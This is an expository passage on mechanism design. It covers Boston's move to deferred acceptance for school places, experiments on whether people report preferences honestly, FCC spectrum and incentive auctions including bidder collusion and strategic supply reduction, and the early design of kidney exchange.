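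At a public hearing that June, a father who had gone through the process 12 times with four children said he had to advise other parents "don't make your first choice your first choice". The school committee voted for the change in July.

The economists had also considered what would happen if parents took a few years to trust the new rule and kept ranking schools as they had before. They ran the lists from 2001–02 through each rule. At the elementary level, the old rule gave 77.9 percent of pupils their stated first choice and deferred acceptance gave 73.7 percent, so the city risked little during the transition.

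### Who gained from the old rule

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) turned Payzant's intuition about the playing field into a theorem. In its model, sincere families always list schools honestly, while sophisticated families choose whatever list is best given what the others do. In equilibrium, the Boston mechanism works as if a sincere pupil had lower priority than every sophisticated pupil at each school she does not list first, whatever priority the district gave her.

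In the three-pupil example, suppose that pupil 2 is sincere and the other two are sophisticated. Pupil 2 lists A first and thereby loses her priority at B. She gets C, while pupils 1 and 3 get their first choices. Under deferred acceptance she would have got B, pupil 1 his second choice and pupil 3 her third. Pupils 1 and 3 gain without having to misreport, because pupil 2 does not protect her priority at B by listing it first.

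Pathak and Sönmez proved that sophisticated pupils do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old rule as they do under deferred acceptance. Other equilibria can be worse for them, but in simulations with Boston's data, the choice of equilibrium affected less than one pupil per entry grade on average. Some sincere pupils also gain from the old rule, at the expense of other sincere pupils who listed the same school lower. The result about sophisticated pupils may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the reform at the hearing and asked the city to give parents more information instead, though this is a guess about her group's motives.

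Other economists argued that the strategic behaviour was useful. Deferred acceptance considers the order in which a family ranks schools, but not how strongly it prefers one to another. When many pupils want the same schools and few have any priority there, a lottery decides, and it treats a family that cares enormously the same as one that is nearly indifferent. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009) showed with a small example in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* that this can leave everyone worse off.

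Three pupils apply to three schools with one place each, and no school gives anyone priority. All three rank the schools the same way. Pupils 1 and 2 value the best, second and worst schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and pupil 3 values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Under deferred acceptance, all three submit the same honest list, so each has a one-third chance of each school and an expected value of 1/3. Under the Boston mechanism, pupil 3 does best to list the second school first, where she is certain of a place worth 0.4 to her. Pupils 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of the best school, so each has an expected value of 0.4. All three are better off than under deferred acceptance because pupil 3, who minds least about missing the best school, does not compete for it.

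The example generalises. If all families rank the schools in the same order and schools have no priorities, every family does at least as well under the Boston mechanism, in any equilibrium where families with the same values behave alike. Families' preferences in Boston were at least similar. In 2007–08, under the new rule, only 8 of 26 schools at the ninth-grade level had more first choices than places, whereas about 22 would have if first choices had been spread at random. Sincere families can also benefit from the Boston mechanism, because sophisticated families avoid the popular schools, which leaves more places there. A pupil who tries for a school elsewhere must also give up her priority in her own neighbourhood, which opens good schools to children from other areas.

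Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda wanted districts to know that strategy-proofness has a drawback, but they did not conclude that Boston should return to its old mechanism. They noted that Seattle had recently done the opposite of Boston, replacing a version of deferred acceptance with a version of the Boston mechanism. Laboratory evidence supports part of their case. *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, an experiment by Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle, created a symmetric setting in which honest reporting can be an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism. In that setting, the Boston mechanism produced better assignments than deferred acceptance.

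How far this case applies depends on the priorities. Where sibling and neighbourhood priorities decide most places, a sincere pupil can lose a lot by failing to use hers, as pupil 2 did. For places decided by lottery, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) proved in *Playing on a Level Field* that, in large markets, each of the two rules has many sincere and many sophisticated pupils who prefer it. A bold list can also reflect wealth rather than strong desire, because a family that can afford a private school if the gamble fails has less reason to play safe. A rule that rewards bold lists can therefore favour wealthier families.

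### What people do when honesty is the best policy

The case for a strategy-proof rule assumes that people will use it honestly. Chen and Sönmez (2006) tested this in *School choice: an experimental study*, with 432 University of Michigan students in 12 sessions of 36. In each session, the students competed for 36 places at seven imaginary schools. Each student had priority at one school in her own district. She earned $16 for a place at her favourite school and as little as $2 for her least favourite, and knew only her own payments. The experimenters read out the rules and gave students 15 minutes to submit a single list of schools, but did not tell them which strategy was best.

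Chen and Sönmez used two sets of preferences. In the realistic set, most participants wanted the same two small, good schools. For the other set, Chen and Sönmez drew the payments at random. Each figure below is based on 72 participants.

| Participants who listed schools honestly | Realistic preferences | Random preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | 14% | 28% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72% | 56% |
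| Top trading cycles | 50% | 43% |

Under the Boston mechanism, participants typically ranked their district school higher than they truly preferred it and the small popular schools lower. The experimenters, unlike the district, knew participants' true preferences. About 71 percent of participants received the school they listed first, but only 28.5 percent received the one they liked best. This is strong evidence that a district cannot judge the Boston mechanism by the share of families who get their stated first choice.

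The results for the other two rules are more awkward for theorists, because between a quarter and more than half of the participants misreported their preferences although they could not gain by it. The researchers counted a list as honest if it was correct down to the participant's district school, where she was sure of a place, so mistakes below that school did not count as misreporting.

Later experiments confirm that people misreport most under the Boston mechanism, but their results differ on which strategy-proof rule people answer most honestly. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, repeated the realistic version with participants who knew everyone's payments, and this time trading cycles produced more honest lists than deferred acceptance. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, found the two about equally good, and found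 that people were much more likely to be honest when they knew little about the others. People seem tempted to use information about others even when it cannot help them under a strategy-proof rule.

A district can also undermine strategy-proofness by limiting the length of the lists. A child who fills a short list with popular schools risks getting no place, so she has good reason to replace one of them with a safer school. In *Constrained School Choice*, an experiment by Caterina Calsamiglia, Guillaume Haeringer and Flip Klijn, more people misreported under such a limit, and most of them did so to include a safe school. This is sensible, unlike misreporting on an unlimited list. New York's limit of 12 programmes leaves some families with the same problem.

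Students playing for $16 might not have thought very hard. Applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, where admissions moved to deferred acceptance in 2014, had far more at stake. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, who had designed the new match, studied their behaviour in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (2016). Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, and applicants ranked the two as separate options. The funding came with no conditions and was a mark of ability, and nobody outside the match would see the lists. An applicant therefore had no good reason to rank a place without funding above the same place with funding.

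Hassidim and colleagues examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them, or more than 19 percent, the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The applicants were highly educated, and the organisers had told them in several ways that they should be honest. The share includes only mistakes that researchers can recognise without knowing an applicant's preferences, so it excludes someone who ranked her second-favourite programme first. Surveys in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, the version of the study published in 2020, indicate that such misreporting was also common.

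Weaker applicants misreported more often. In a laboratory experiment, the same researchers changed how desirable participants expected to be and found that lower expectations caused more misreporting. Many of these mistakes may be harmless, since an applicant loses nothing by leaving out a place she could never have won. But if she is wrong about her chances, she can give up funding for no reason. *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues) reviews evidence from several countries and repeatedly finds that people misreport more when they expect stronger competition and when they score lower on measures of cognitive ability. A strategy-proof rule therefore achieves only part of the equal treatment that Boston wanted, because it removes the advantage of clever lists but some families will still harm themselves with bad ones.

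Some economists think that people leave attractive options off their lists partly out of confusion and partly on purpose, because they dread hoping for something and being turned down. If so, better instructions would help only some people, and the others' lists would still not show what they most want.

Misreporting also weakens the fairness guarantee. Suppose pupil 2 in the first example is discouraged and lists C first. Deferred acceptance gives her C, pupil 1 gets B and pupil 3 gets A. Nobody has justified envy according to the submitted lists, but pupil 2 does according to her real preferences, because she would rather be at B and has the highest priority there.

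### Making the right choice obvious

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the Harvard economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people fail to see that honesty is safe. The usual proof requires a participant to check, for everything the others might do, that honesty is at least as good as any alternative. Li asked which rules are safe even for someone who cannot reason in this way.

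His definition compares two strategies at the first moment when they call for different actions. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every such moment, the worst result it could still lead to is at least as good as the best result the alternative could still lead to. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test. Ana values the painting at 10 and is wondering whether to bid 10 or 9. If she bids 10, at worst she loses and gains nothing, while if she bids 9, at best nobody else bids and she gets the painting for free, gaining 10. Comparing only these two outcomes, she might well bid 9. To see her mistake, she has to notice that if nobody else bid, a bid of 10 would also have won the painting for free.

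Now suppose the auctioneer uses an ascending clock. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one left pays the price at which her final rival dropped out. Ana plans to stay until the price reaches 10. At a price of 6, leaving would gain her nothing, and the worst outcome of sticking to her plan is the same. At a price above 10, she could win only at a loss. She never has to think about what the others might do. If everyone follows the dominant strategy, the two auctions give the painting to the same person at the same price, so the classical theory treats them as equivalent.

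Li tested the difference with 144 participants in groups of four. In the clock auction, people stayed closer to their true values than in the sealed auction, especially in the early rounds. He also compared two versions of a serial dictatorship in which each group divided four money prizes. In one, participants submitted ranked lists, and a computer processed them in order of the participants' priority. In the other, they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. The result differed from the dominant-strategy outcome in 36 percent of games with lists, but only 7 percent of games with turns. The prizes and the rule for dividing them were the same, so the difference must come from how the choice was presented.

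School districts can make only limited use of this. In the three-pupil example, an honest list might leave pupil 3 at C, while a list with B first might get her B, so honesty is not obviously dominant for her under deferred acceptance. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can be obviously strategy-proof, even if pupils answer questions one at a time. A district that wants to rule out justified envy therefore has to rely on explanation and trust to get honest lists. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a summary of research on what pupils know and believe when they apply, reports that mistaken beliefs led to justified envy even in a setting where the best strategy counted as obvious.

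A theorem about incentives predicts people's behavior only if they understand the incentive and believe the rule will work as announced. Boston's reform did not depend on every family understanding the incentive, because following the official advice could no longer hurt them. The estimates of how much New York's pupils gained depend more on whether families understood it, because the researchers treated the children's lists as honest statements of what they wanted.

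## Efficiency through prices: the spectrum auctions

A family's ranked list does not show how strongly it prefers one school to another, but a government that sells something can ask buyers to show how much they want it by offering money. The United States began auctioning radio licences in 1994. The economists who designed the auctions aimed for allocative efficiency, which means distributing goods so that the recipients' total willingness to pay for them is as high as possible.

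### From hearings and lotteries to auctions

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments license the use of radio spectrum. In the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues most of these licences, and for decades it gave them away, at first through hearings in which applicants argued over who would serve the public best. When mobile phones brought in more applicants than it could hold hearings for, it switched to lotteries. These attracted hundreds of thousands of applications in the 1980s, many from people with no plan to run a phone network. John McMillan, an economist who advised the FCC, described a partnership of dentists that won the cellular licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

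A lottery can do harm even if the winners can sell to better users, because resale is a bargain like the sale of the piano, and some worthwhile bargains fail. Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that the government should instead use competitive prices to find the firms that would make the best use of the airwaves.

Congress authorised auctions in 1993. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the stated aim was "efficient and intensive use of the electromagnetic spectrum", with revenue second. The law also requires the FCC to give small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups a chance to take part. The FCC has mostly tried to do this by giving small bidders a discount on their bids.

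Efficiency, revenue and benefit to consumers can require different winners. Suppose a town has two licences. A firm that owned both could charge high prices and earn 10. If two rival firms owned one each, competition would lower prices, so each firm would earn 3 and customers would save 8. The single firm can outbid the rivals, because 10 is more than 3 + 3, and that outcome is efficient in the narrow sense that counts only the bidders' values. Yet firms and customers together would be better off by 4 with two rivals. A regulator that cares about customers therefore has to add a rule to the auction, such as a limit on how many licences one firm may hold.

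Auction revenue has some social value because it can replace taxes that discourage work and investment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites estimates that this discouragement costs the economy between 17 and 56 cents per dollar of tax. But the Academy warns against maximising revenue, since the surest way to raise bids is to offer the winner a monopoly.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

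Theorists already had a strategy-proof and efficient rule for selling many goods at once. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction, and it belongs to the same family as the footbridge mechanism. Bidders name a value for every package of licences they might want. The seller chooses the assignment with the highest total value according to the bids. Each bidder then pays the loss that her presence causes the others:

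payment = W − V

Here W is the highest total value the other bidders could get if she did not take part, and V is the total value they get in the chosen assignment. If there is only one licence, W for the winner is the second-highest value and V is zero, so she pays the second-highest bid.

The payment rule makes honesty a dominant strategy. If the bidder's true value for what she gets is v, her gain is v + V − W. Her report cannot change W. The seller picks the assignment that maximises the sum of all reported values, so if she reports honestly, the seller maximises v + V and therefore her gain. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit Vickrey with the first serious attempt by an economist to analyse market rules in detail and design better ones. Their title reflects how seldom anyone uses his rule for more than one good.

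A small example shows why. One bidder offers 10 for licences A and B together and nothing for either alone. A second offers 10 for A, and a third offers 10 for B. The second and third win, since their bids add up to 20. Without the second bidder, the other two could have got a total value of at most 10, which is what they get now, because the third wins B. The second therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and by the same calculation so does the third. The government gives away both licences although the first bidder was ready to pay 10 for them.

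The government and the losing bidder would both prefer a private deal. The same kind of temptation made unstable matches break down in the market for doctors. The result also gives the seller a reason to turn bidders away. Without the third bidder, the first two would have tied, and the winner would have paid 10.

Collusion is also easy. Suppose the second and third bidders really value their licences at only 3 each. If everyone bids honestly, the first wins both licences and pays 6. If the second and third agree to bid 10 each, they win and pay nothing. One bidder using two names could do the same, and strategy-proofness does not prevent either tactic.

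All these problems arise because the first bidder wants both licences or neither. For this bidder the licences are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than separately. If the first bidder had been willing to pay 10 for either licence alone, the second and third would each have paid 10. Phone companies did regard licences as complements, because a network that covers neighbouring regions is worth more to its customers.

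The FCC had practical objections too. Charles River Associates, a consultancy that advised it, pointed out that VCG prices discriminate in favour of large bidders and that the rule is hard to run with more than a fairly small number of licences. Ten licences can form 1,023 packages, and 50 can form more than a quadrillion. The guarantee of efficiency also assumes that each bidder knows what a licence is worth to her, but in 1994 nobody knew how many Americans would buy a mobile phone. The firm with the most optimistic forecast therefore tends to win and may pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Firms can correct their forecasts during an auction if they see how others bid, but in a sealed auction they can't see this.

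### All licences at once, in many rounds

For its first auctions, in 1994, the FCC adopted the simultaneous multiple-round auction. The design drew on one proposal by Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, Stanford economists who later shared a Nobel prize, and another by Preston McAfee, though people still dispute who deserves the credit. It works as follows:

1. All licences open for bidding together, at low prices.
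2. In each round, bidders may raise the price of any licences they want by one or more fixed steps.
3. After each round, the FCC announces the highest bid on every licence. Whoever made it is the provisional winner.
4. The auction closes only when nobody wants to raise any price. The provisional winners then pay what they bid.

Because every licence stays open to bids until the auction ends, a firm that is outbid on one licence can switch to a similar one, which keeps the prices of similar licences close together. But each firm would like to wait and see what others are willing to pay, and if they all waited, the auction would stall. An activity rule prevents this. In a simple version, a bidder who starts with the right to bid on ten licences but bids on or provisionally holds only six may compete for no more than six from then on.

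The format works well when licences are substitutes, but a bidder who wants a package can lose money because she has to bid on each licence separately. Take again the bidder to whom A and B are worth 10 together and nothing apart. Her rival for A will pay up to 5, and her rival for B up to 7. When the first rival drops out, she is committed to paying about 5 for A. If she gives up on B, she loses the 5. If she keeps bidding until B reaches 7, she pays 12 for something worth 10 and loses only 2, so she keeps bidding. The outcome is also inefficient, since the licences were worth 12 to the two rivals.

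Economists call this the exposure problem. A cautious bidder who foresees it may stay away even when her rivals value the licences at 3 and 4 and she ought to win. Fox and Bajari note that such packages are especially important in the United States. The FCC divides the country into many small areas and lets firms discover which ones belong together, whereas European governments often sell nationwide licences. Theory therefore does not guarantee that the American allocation is efficient.

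Designers responded with the combinatorial clock auction, which Britain adopted for spectrum in 2008 and many other countries have used since. The auctioneer announces a price for each licence, and each bidder names the one package it would buy at those prices. Prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply. Bidders may then submit further sealed bids for packages, and the auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total value and sets prices using a modified VCG rule. Bidders don't risk winning only part of a package. But honest bidding is not a dominant strategy, and a firm can place bids it expects to lose to make a competitor pay more.

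### Buying less to pay less

Large bidders have a different reason to distort their bids. Suppose the FCC sells two identical licences. A large firm values each at 10, and a small firm wants only one and values it at 8. If the large firm bids for both, the price rises until the small firm drops out at 8, and the large firm earns 2 on each licence, or 4 in total. If the large firm instead bids for only one from the start, the small firm takes the other, bidding stops at a price near 0, and the large firm earns about 10.

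This is called demand reduction. The government's revenue falls from 16 to almost nothing, and the total value of the allocation falls from 20 to 18 because one licence goes to the firm that values it less. Under the VCG rule, the large firm would have no reason to reduce its demand. It would pay 8 for the pair, because the small firm loses a licence it values at 8, and would earn 12. In laboratory experiments, John Kagel and Dan Levin found clear demand reduction in sealed-bid auctions and even more in ascending auctions, where bidders can see at once that holding back has ended the competition.

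Paul Klemperer (2002) argued that ascending auctions are very vulnerable to collusion, even when the firms dividing up the licences never meet secretly. In the FCC's auction of 1996–97, US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the FCC's list of markets. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West then bid $313,378 for a licence in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win and in which US West had shown no interest. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz found this and similar bids in the auction records. The FCC later restricted bids to a menu of fixed amounts, so that bidders could no longer put messages in the last digits.

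Despite these weaknesses, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judges that the format has generally worked well. Governments from Canada to India copied it, and a British auction in 2000 raised about $34 billion. The Academy also credits the 1994 auctions with some $20 billion, twice the forecast, but that figure probably covers about two years of sales, since the first auction raised only $617 million. High revenue does not prove that the licences went to the right firms. Efficiency is much harder to check than revenue because nobody outside the firms knows what each licence was worth to them.

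### Winners who did not pay

An auction finds the firm willing to pay most only if bidders actually have to pay. In 1996 the FCC reserved a block of licences for small firms and let them pay in instalments over ten years. NextWave, a new company, bid $4.7 billion for 63 of them. It paid a deposit of about a tenth of that and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and resold the frequencies in January 2001, in an auction that raised nearly $17 billion. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation had violated bankruptcy law, so the resale was invalid. Much of the spectrum went unused while the case continued.

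The instalment plan was meant to help small firms, but it also changed who would win. A firm that can pay later can keep the licence if the licence's value rises and default if it falls. This option is worth most to a company with little to lose, so the highest bidder may not be the firm that would run the best network.

The FCC had further trouble with small-business discounts in its auction of AWS-3 licences, which cover a set of frequencies for mobile broadband. The auction ran from November 2014 to January 2015 and raised over $41 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) describes the case. Two bidders, Northstar and SNR, certified that their revenues were low enough for a 25 percent discount. They won 702 of the 1,611 licences sold, with bids of over $13 billion. Rival bidders objected that the satellite television company DISH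 controlled both. The FCC found that DISH had supplied about 98 percent of the money for their winning bids and held 85 percent of the equity in each, and it refused discounts worth about $3.3 billion. The two firms then paid in full for about 500 licences and defaulted on the other 197, for which they had bid about $3.4 billion.

The FCC kept the frequencies in its inventory for more than a decade. The firms fought the decision in court until 2023, and by then the FCC's authority to hold auctions had expired. In December 2024, Congress ordered the FCC to resell the frequencies, chiefly to pay for removing Chinese-made equipment from small carriers' networks.

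Bidding in the resale began on 2 June 2026 and lasted 72 rounds. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) lists seven winners, who bought all 200 licences on offer for $3.57 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, this was slightly more than the defaulting firms had bid for nearly the same licences in 2015. The price of the most valuable licence, for New York, fell from $1.3 billion to about $974 million. According to Inside Towers' *Big 3 Are Big Winners in Auction 113*, the three national carriers gained most. Discounts for small and rural bidders totalled only $541,250, which suggests these bidders bought very little.

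The penalty for the old default may have influenced the new bidding. EchoStar, the parent company of DISH, would have had to make up the difference if the resale had raised less than $2.9 billion. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that an analyst saw one bidder give up about 100 licences as soon as the total passed $3 billion. The analyst inferred that EchoStar had been bidding to push up prices until it was safe from having to cover a shortfall. Nobody has confirmed this. Making a defaulter cover any shortfall discourages default, but it also gives the defaulter a reason to bid in the resale for licences it does not want.

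### Buying spectrum back

By 2010 smartphones had made mobile spectrum scarce, while only about a tenth of American households with television still received it over the air. Broadcasters held licences to their frequencies, so the FCC proposed to buy out some stations and sell the cleared spectrum to mobile carriers. Congress approved the plan in 2012. The incentive auction of 2016–17 combined a reverse auction, in which stations competed to sell, with a forward auction, in which carriers competed to buy.

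Trade of this kind has a limit that one-sided sales do not. As with the piano, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no mechanism with voluntary participation can ensure that a sale takes place exactly when the buyer values the good more than the owner does. The theorem applies when the two valuations are independent, no outsider contributes money, and the valuations' possible ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a sale is worthwhile.

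The VCG rule needs an outside subsidy when an owner sells a licence to a buyer. Suppose the owner values the licence at c and the buyer values it at v, with v greater than c. The buyer pays c and the owner receives v, so both can safely be honest, but someone else has to supply v − c, which is the entire gain from the trade. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6 for each pair who meet. Other payment rules cannot reduce it. A buyer with a high valuation could pretend to have a slightly lower one, so the mechanism must leave her enough profit to make the pretence pointless. It must do the same for the owner, who could overstate his valuation. In this case, those required profits add up to as much as the buyer and owner earn under the VCG rule.

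The FCC's rules required the carriers' payments to cover the payments to stations, so the FCC could not promise to make every worthwhile trade and accepted that it might clear less spectrum than would be ideal. With many buyers and sellers, the lost value can be small, because a mechanism can drop the least valuable trades and keep the rest.

### A falling price and a million constraints

The stations' side of the auction used a descending clock. The FCC offered each station a high price to go off the air and then lowered the offers step by step. At each step, a station could accept the current offer and stay in the auction, or leave permanently and keep broadcasting.

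Suppose four stations in one city would interfere with one another on the same channel, and the FCC wants to keep only two channels for television, so it has to buy two stations. Staying on the air is worth 14 to North's owner, 9 to East's, 6 to South's and 4 to West's. The clock price starts at 20. When it reaches 14, North leaves the auction and takes a channel. At 9, East leaves and takes the other. No channel is left for South or West, so their price stops falling and the FCC buys each for 9, removing the two stations that were worth least as broadcasters.

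The dominant strategy for an owner with only one station is to stay in the auction while the price is above the station's value and leave when it drops below. This strategy is also obviously safe in Li's sense, like staying in the ascending clock auction for the painting. Milgrom and Ilya Segal analysed this family of auctions and called them deferred-acceptance auctions because acceptances stay provisional until the end, as in the doctors' match.

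In the real auction, it was computationally hard to decide whether a station could still leave the auction. Stations that stayed on the air had to move to new channels in a smaller band so that the carriers could have one continuous block across the country. Many pairs of stations, even in different cities, could not share a channel or use neighbouring ones. A station in New York might fit only if one in Philadelphia moved, which might in turn affect one in Baltimore. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counts more than a million such constraints.

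The problem resembles colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and the auction software had to solve a new one whenever a station might leave the auction. If the software could not find a channel for a station in the time available, it treated the station as unable to leave and stopped lowering its price. The FCC might then pay too much for the station, but it would never promise a channel that did not exist. VCG payments would have required the exact best solution for the whole country, and another with each winning station removed in turn.

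### Four attempts to reach a deal

The FCC did not know how much spectrum it could afford to clear. It started with a target of 126 megahertz (MHz), the equivalent of 21 television channels, and ran the reverse auction to see what clearing that much would cost. It then ran the forward auction to see what carriers would pay. If the carriers' bids fell short, it lowered the target and tried again. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for each stage.

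| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Carriers' offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Between the third stage and the fourth, the amount of spectrum fell by 22 percent and its cost by 75 percent. The last few stations the FCC would have needed for the higher targets were extremely expensive, because few other stations could have freed the same channels. Carriers' offers hardly changed from stage to stage. Observers had expected carriers to bid more, and most said weak demand caused the drop from 126 to 84 MHz.

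The auction closed on 30 March 2017, a year and a day after it began. Of the 2,194 eligible stations, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a less desirable band. Mobile companies acquired a national block of spectrum from broadcasters who had all sold voluntarily, and more than $7 billion of the auction's proceeds went to the Treasury. The FCC finished moving the remaining stations to their new channels in mid-2020.

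### Owners with several stations

The proof that honest bidding is safe for stations assumes that each owner decides about only one station. Many owners had more than one, and after the FCC announced the auction, private equity firms also bought stations, often several in the same city.

Suppose one company in the example owns South and West. If it bids honestly for both, it sells both at 9 and gains 3 + 5 = 8. But it can instead take South out of the auction at the start. South then uses one of the two channels, and North takes the other when the price reaches 14. The FCC has to buy East and West at 14 each.

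| | Separate owners | One owner of South and West |
|---|---|---|
| Stations the FCC buys | South and West | East and West |
| Price per station | 9 | 14 |
| Total payout | 18 | 28 |
| Broadcasting value lost | 10 | 13 |

The company gains 10 on West and still has South. East's owner gains 5 without having done anything unusual. This strategic supply reduction is the seller's version of demand reduction.

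To measure the effect of withholding stations, Doraszelski and colleagues first estimated each station's value as a broadcaster from data on revenue and costs. They then simulated a simplified version of the reverse auction twice, first with every station bidding honestly and then with owners of several stations free to withhold some. Strategic bidding raised payouts by 42.4 percent at the original target of 126 MHz and by 13.5 percent at the final target of 84 MHz. If the lower percentage applied to the $10.1 billion that the FCC paid, strategic bidding would account for about $1.2 billion of it. Owners of single stations, as a group, gained almost as much as the owners who withheld stations.

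The bidding of the private equity firms fits this account. In the auction, they sold 40 percent of the stations they had acquired, and they sold another 54 percent soon afterwards. They made money on the first group, often a lot, and lost money on the second, as one would expect if some purchases served only to raise the price of others. However, these firms owned only a small share of the stations held in groups, so speculators were not the main cause of the problem.

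The percentages come from simulations, not from comparing two real auctions. They depend on the estimated station values and on assumptions about how much owners coordinated across cities. The simulations also predicted much lower payouts than the FCC made. The researchers attribute much of that gap to assumptions that limited strategic bidding or overstated supply, so they consider their estimates conservative.

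In the same study's simulations, the FCC bought largely the same stations whether or not owners bid strategically, and that set was close to the most efficient possible. Strategic bidding mostly moved money from taxpayers to broadcasters. This measure of efficiency leaves out the hidden cost of taxes. At 17 to 56 cents per dollar, an overpayment of $1.2 billion would waste between $200 million and $700 million. The measure also leaves out viewers, because a station's value to its owner depends on its profits, not on how much its audience would miss it.

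Doraszelski and colleagues also tested a remedy. Owners lose least by withholding stations that would have earned little in the auction anyway, so they simulated a rule that stopped owners from withdrawing only those stations. The rule removed between 71 and 89 percent of the extra payout. The FCC could have written such a rule in advance, because it required only information about each licence that was available before bidding began.

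## Allocation without prices: kidney exchange and the problem of participation

The FCC could pay television stations to give up their channels, but almost every country forbids patients to buy a kidney. Economists who wanted more transplants therefore had to design a market where people trade kidneys for kidneys. They fairly quickly worked out how to match patients and donors. Getting hospitals to enter all their patients in the same exchange has been much harder.

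### The ban on payment

Most people can stay healthy with one kidney, so a patient with kidney failure may have a relative or friend who is willing to donate. Often the patient can't use that donor's kidney. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can receive only from type O donors. Type A donors can give to A and AB patients, type B donors to B and AB patients, and AB donors only to AB patients. Even when the blood types are compatible, the patient may have antibodies that would attack the donor's kidney. A patient and a willing donor whose kidney the patient can't use are called an incompatible pair.

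American hospitals transplant roughly 28,000 kidneys a year, most of them from people who have died. According to the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, more than 94,000 Americans are waiting for one. The number of transplants fell by 116 in 2025 because fewer kidneys came from deceased donors, although transplants from living donors rose by more than 100.

Gary Becker and Julio Elías argued in 2007 that paying living donors could eliminate the waiting list, an idea most bioethicists reject. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), Roth called a transaction repugnant if some people want to engage in it and others want to stop them. One of his examples is eating horse meat, which is legal in much of Europe, though Californians voted to ban its sale. Often people object only when money is involved. They admire a woman who gives her brother a kidney, but many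 would object if she sold it to a stranger. Opponents of payment worry that it would treat the body as an object, push poor people into selling, and open the way to worse practices. Roth argued that even designers who don't share these views have to account for them, because repugnance limits a market as firmly as technology does and nobody can adopt a scheme that ignores it.

Kidney exchange came close to violating a 1984 American law that prohibits acquiring an organ for "valuable consideration", because someone who donates to a stranger so that her husband will get a kidney receives something valuable. In December 2007 Congress passed the Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act, which confirmed that paired donation does not violate the ban.

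### Cycles and chains

Suppose Ana has blood type A and her husband has type B. Ben has type B and his sister has type O, but he has antibodies against her kidney. Carla has type O and her father has type A. In a two-way exchange, Ana's husband could give to Ben and Ben's sister could give to Ana. Carla would then go without a transplant. In a three-way exchange, Ana's husband gives to Ben, Ben's sister gives to Carla, and Carla's father gives to Ana. All three patients get a kidney because the type O kidney goes to Carla, who can't use any other type.

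Surgeons at first performed all the operations in an exchange at once, because a donor might back out after the patient she cared about had received a kidney, as HealthDay's *Non-Simultaneous Transplants Can Increase Kidney Donation* explains. If Ana received her kidney on Monday and her husband changed his mind on Tuesday, Ben would have no transplant. He also could not join another exchange, because his sister would have already given away her kidney. But simultaneous surgery needs an operating room and a team for every donor and every patient, so a three-way exchange needs six of each.

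A donor who has no particular patient in mind can start a chain instead. She gives to the patient in one pair, that patient's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. The last donor usually gives to someone on the waiting list who has no donor. Every pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so the operations can be spread over months. If a donor backs out, the next patient loses an expected transplant, but that patient's own donor still has a kidney to offer.

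*A Nonsimultaneous, Extended, Altruistic-Donor Chain* (Rees, Kopke and colleagues, 2009) reported the first long chain of this kind. It began in July 2007 with a single donor and led to ten transplants over eight months, at six centres in five states. Some donors gave a kidney as long as five months after their own patients had received one. Chains later overtook cycles and came to account for about 90 percent of transplants at the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange platform. A typical chain there has only four or five transplants.

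### Choosing the exchanges

Doctors performed the first American exchange in 2000, between two pairs at the same hospital in Rhode Island. In *Kidney Exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004) proposed organising exchanges on a large scale. They adapted top trading cycles, the rule that New Orleans later tried for school places, and added chains that ended with the waiting list. Patients would rank the kidneys they could use, and ranking them honestly would be a dominant strategy.

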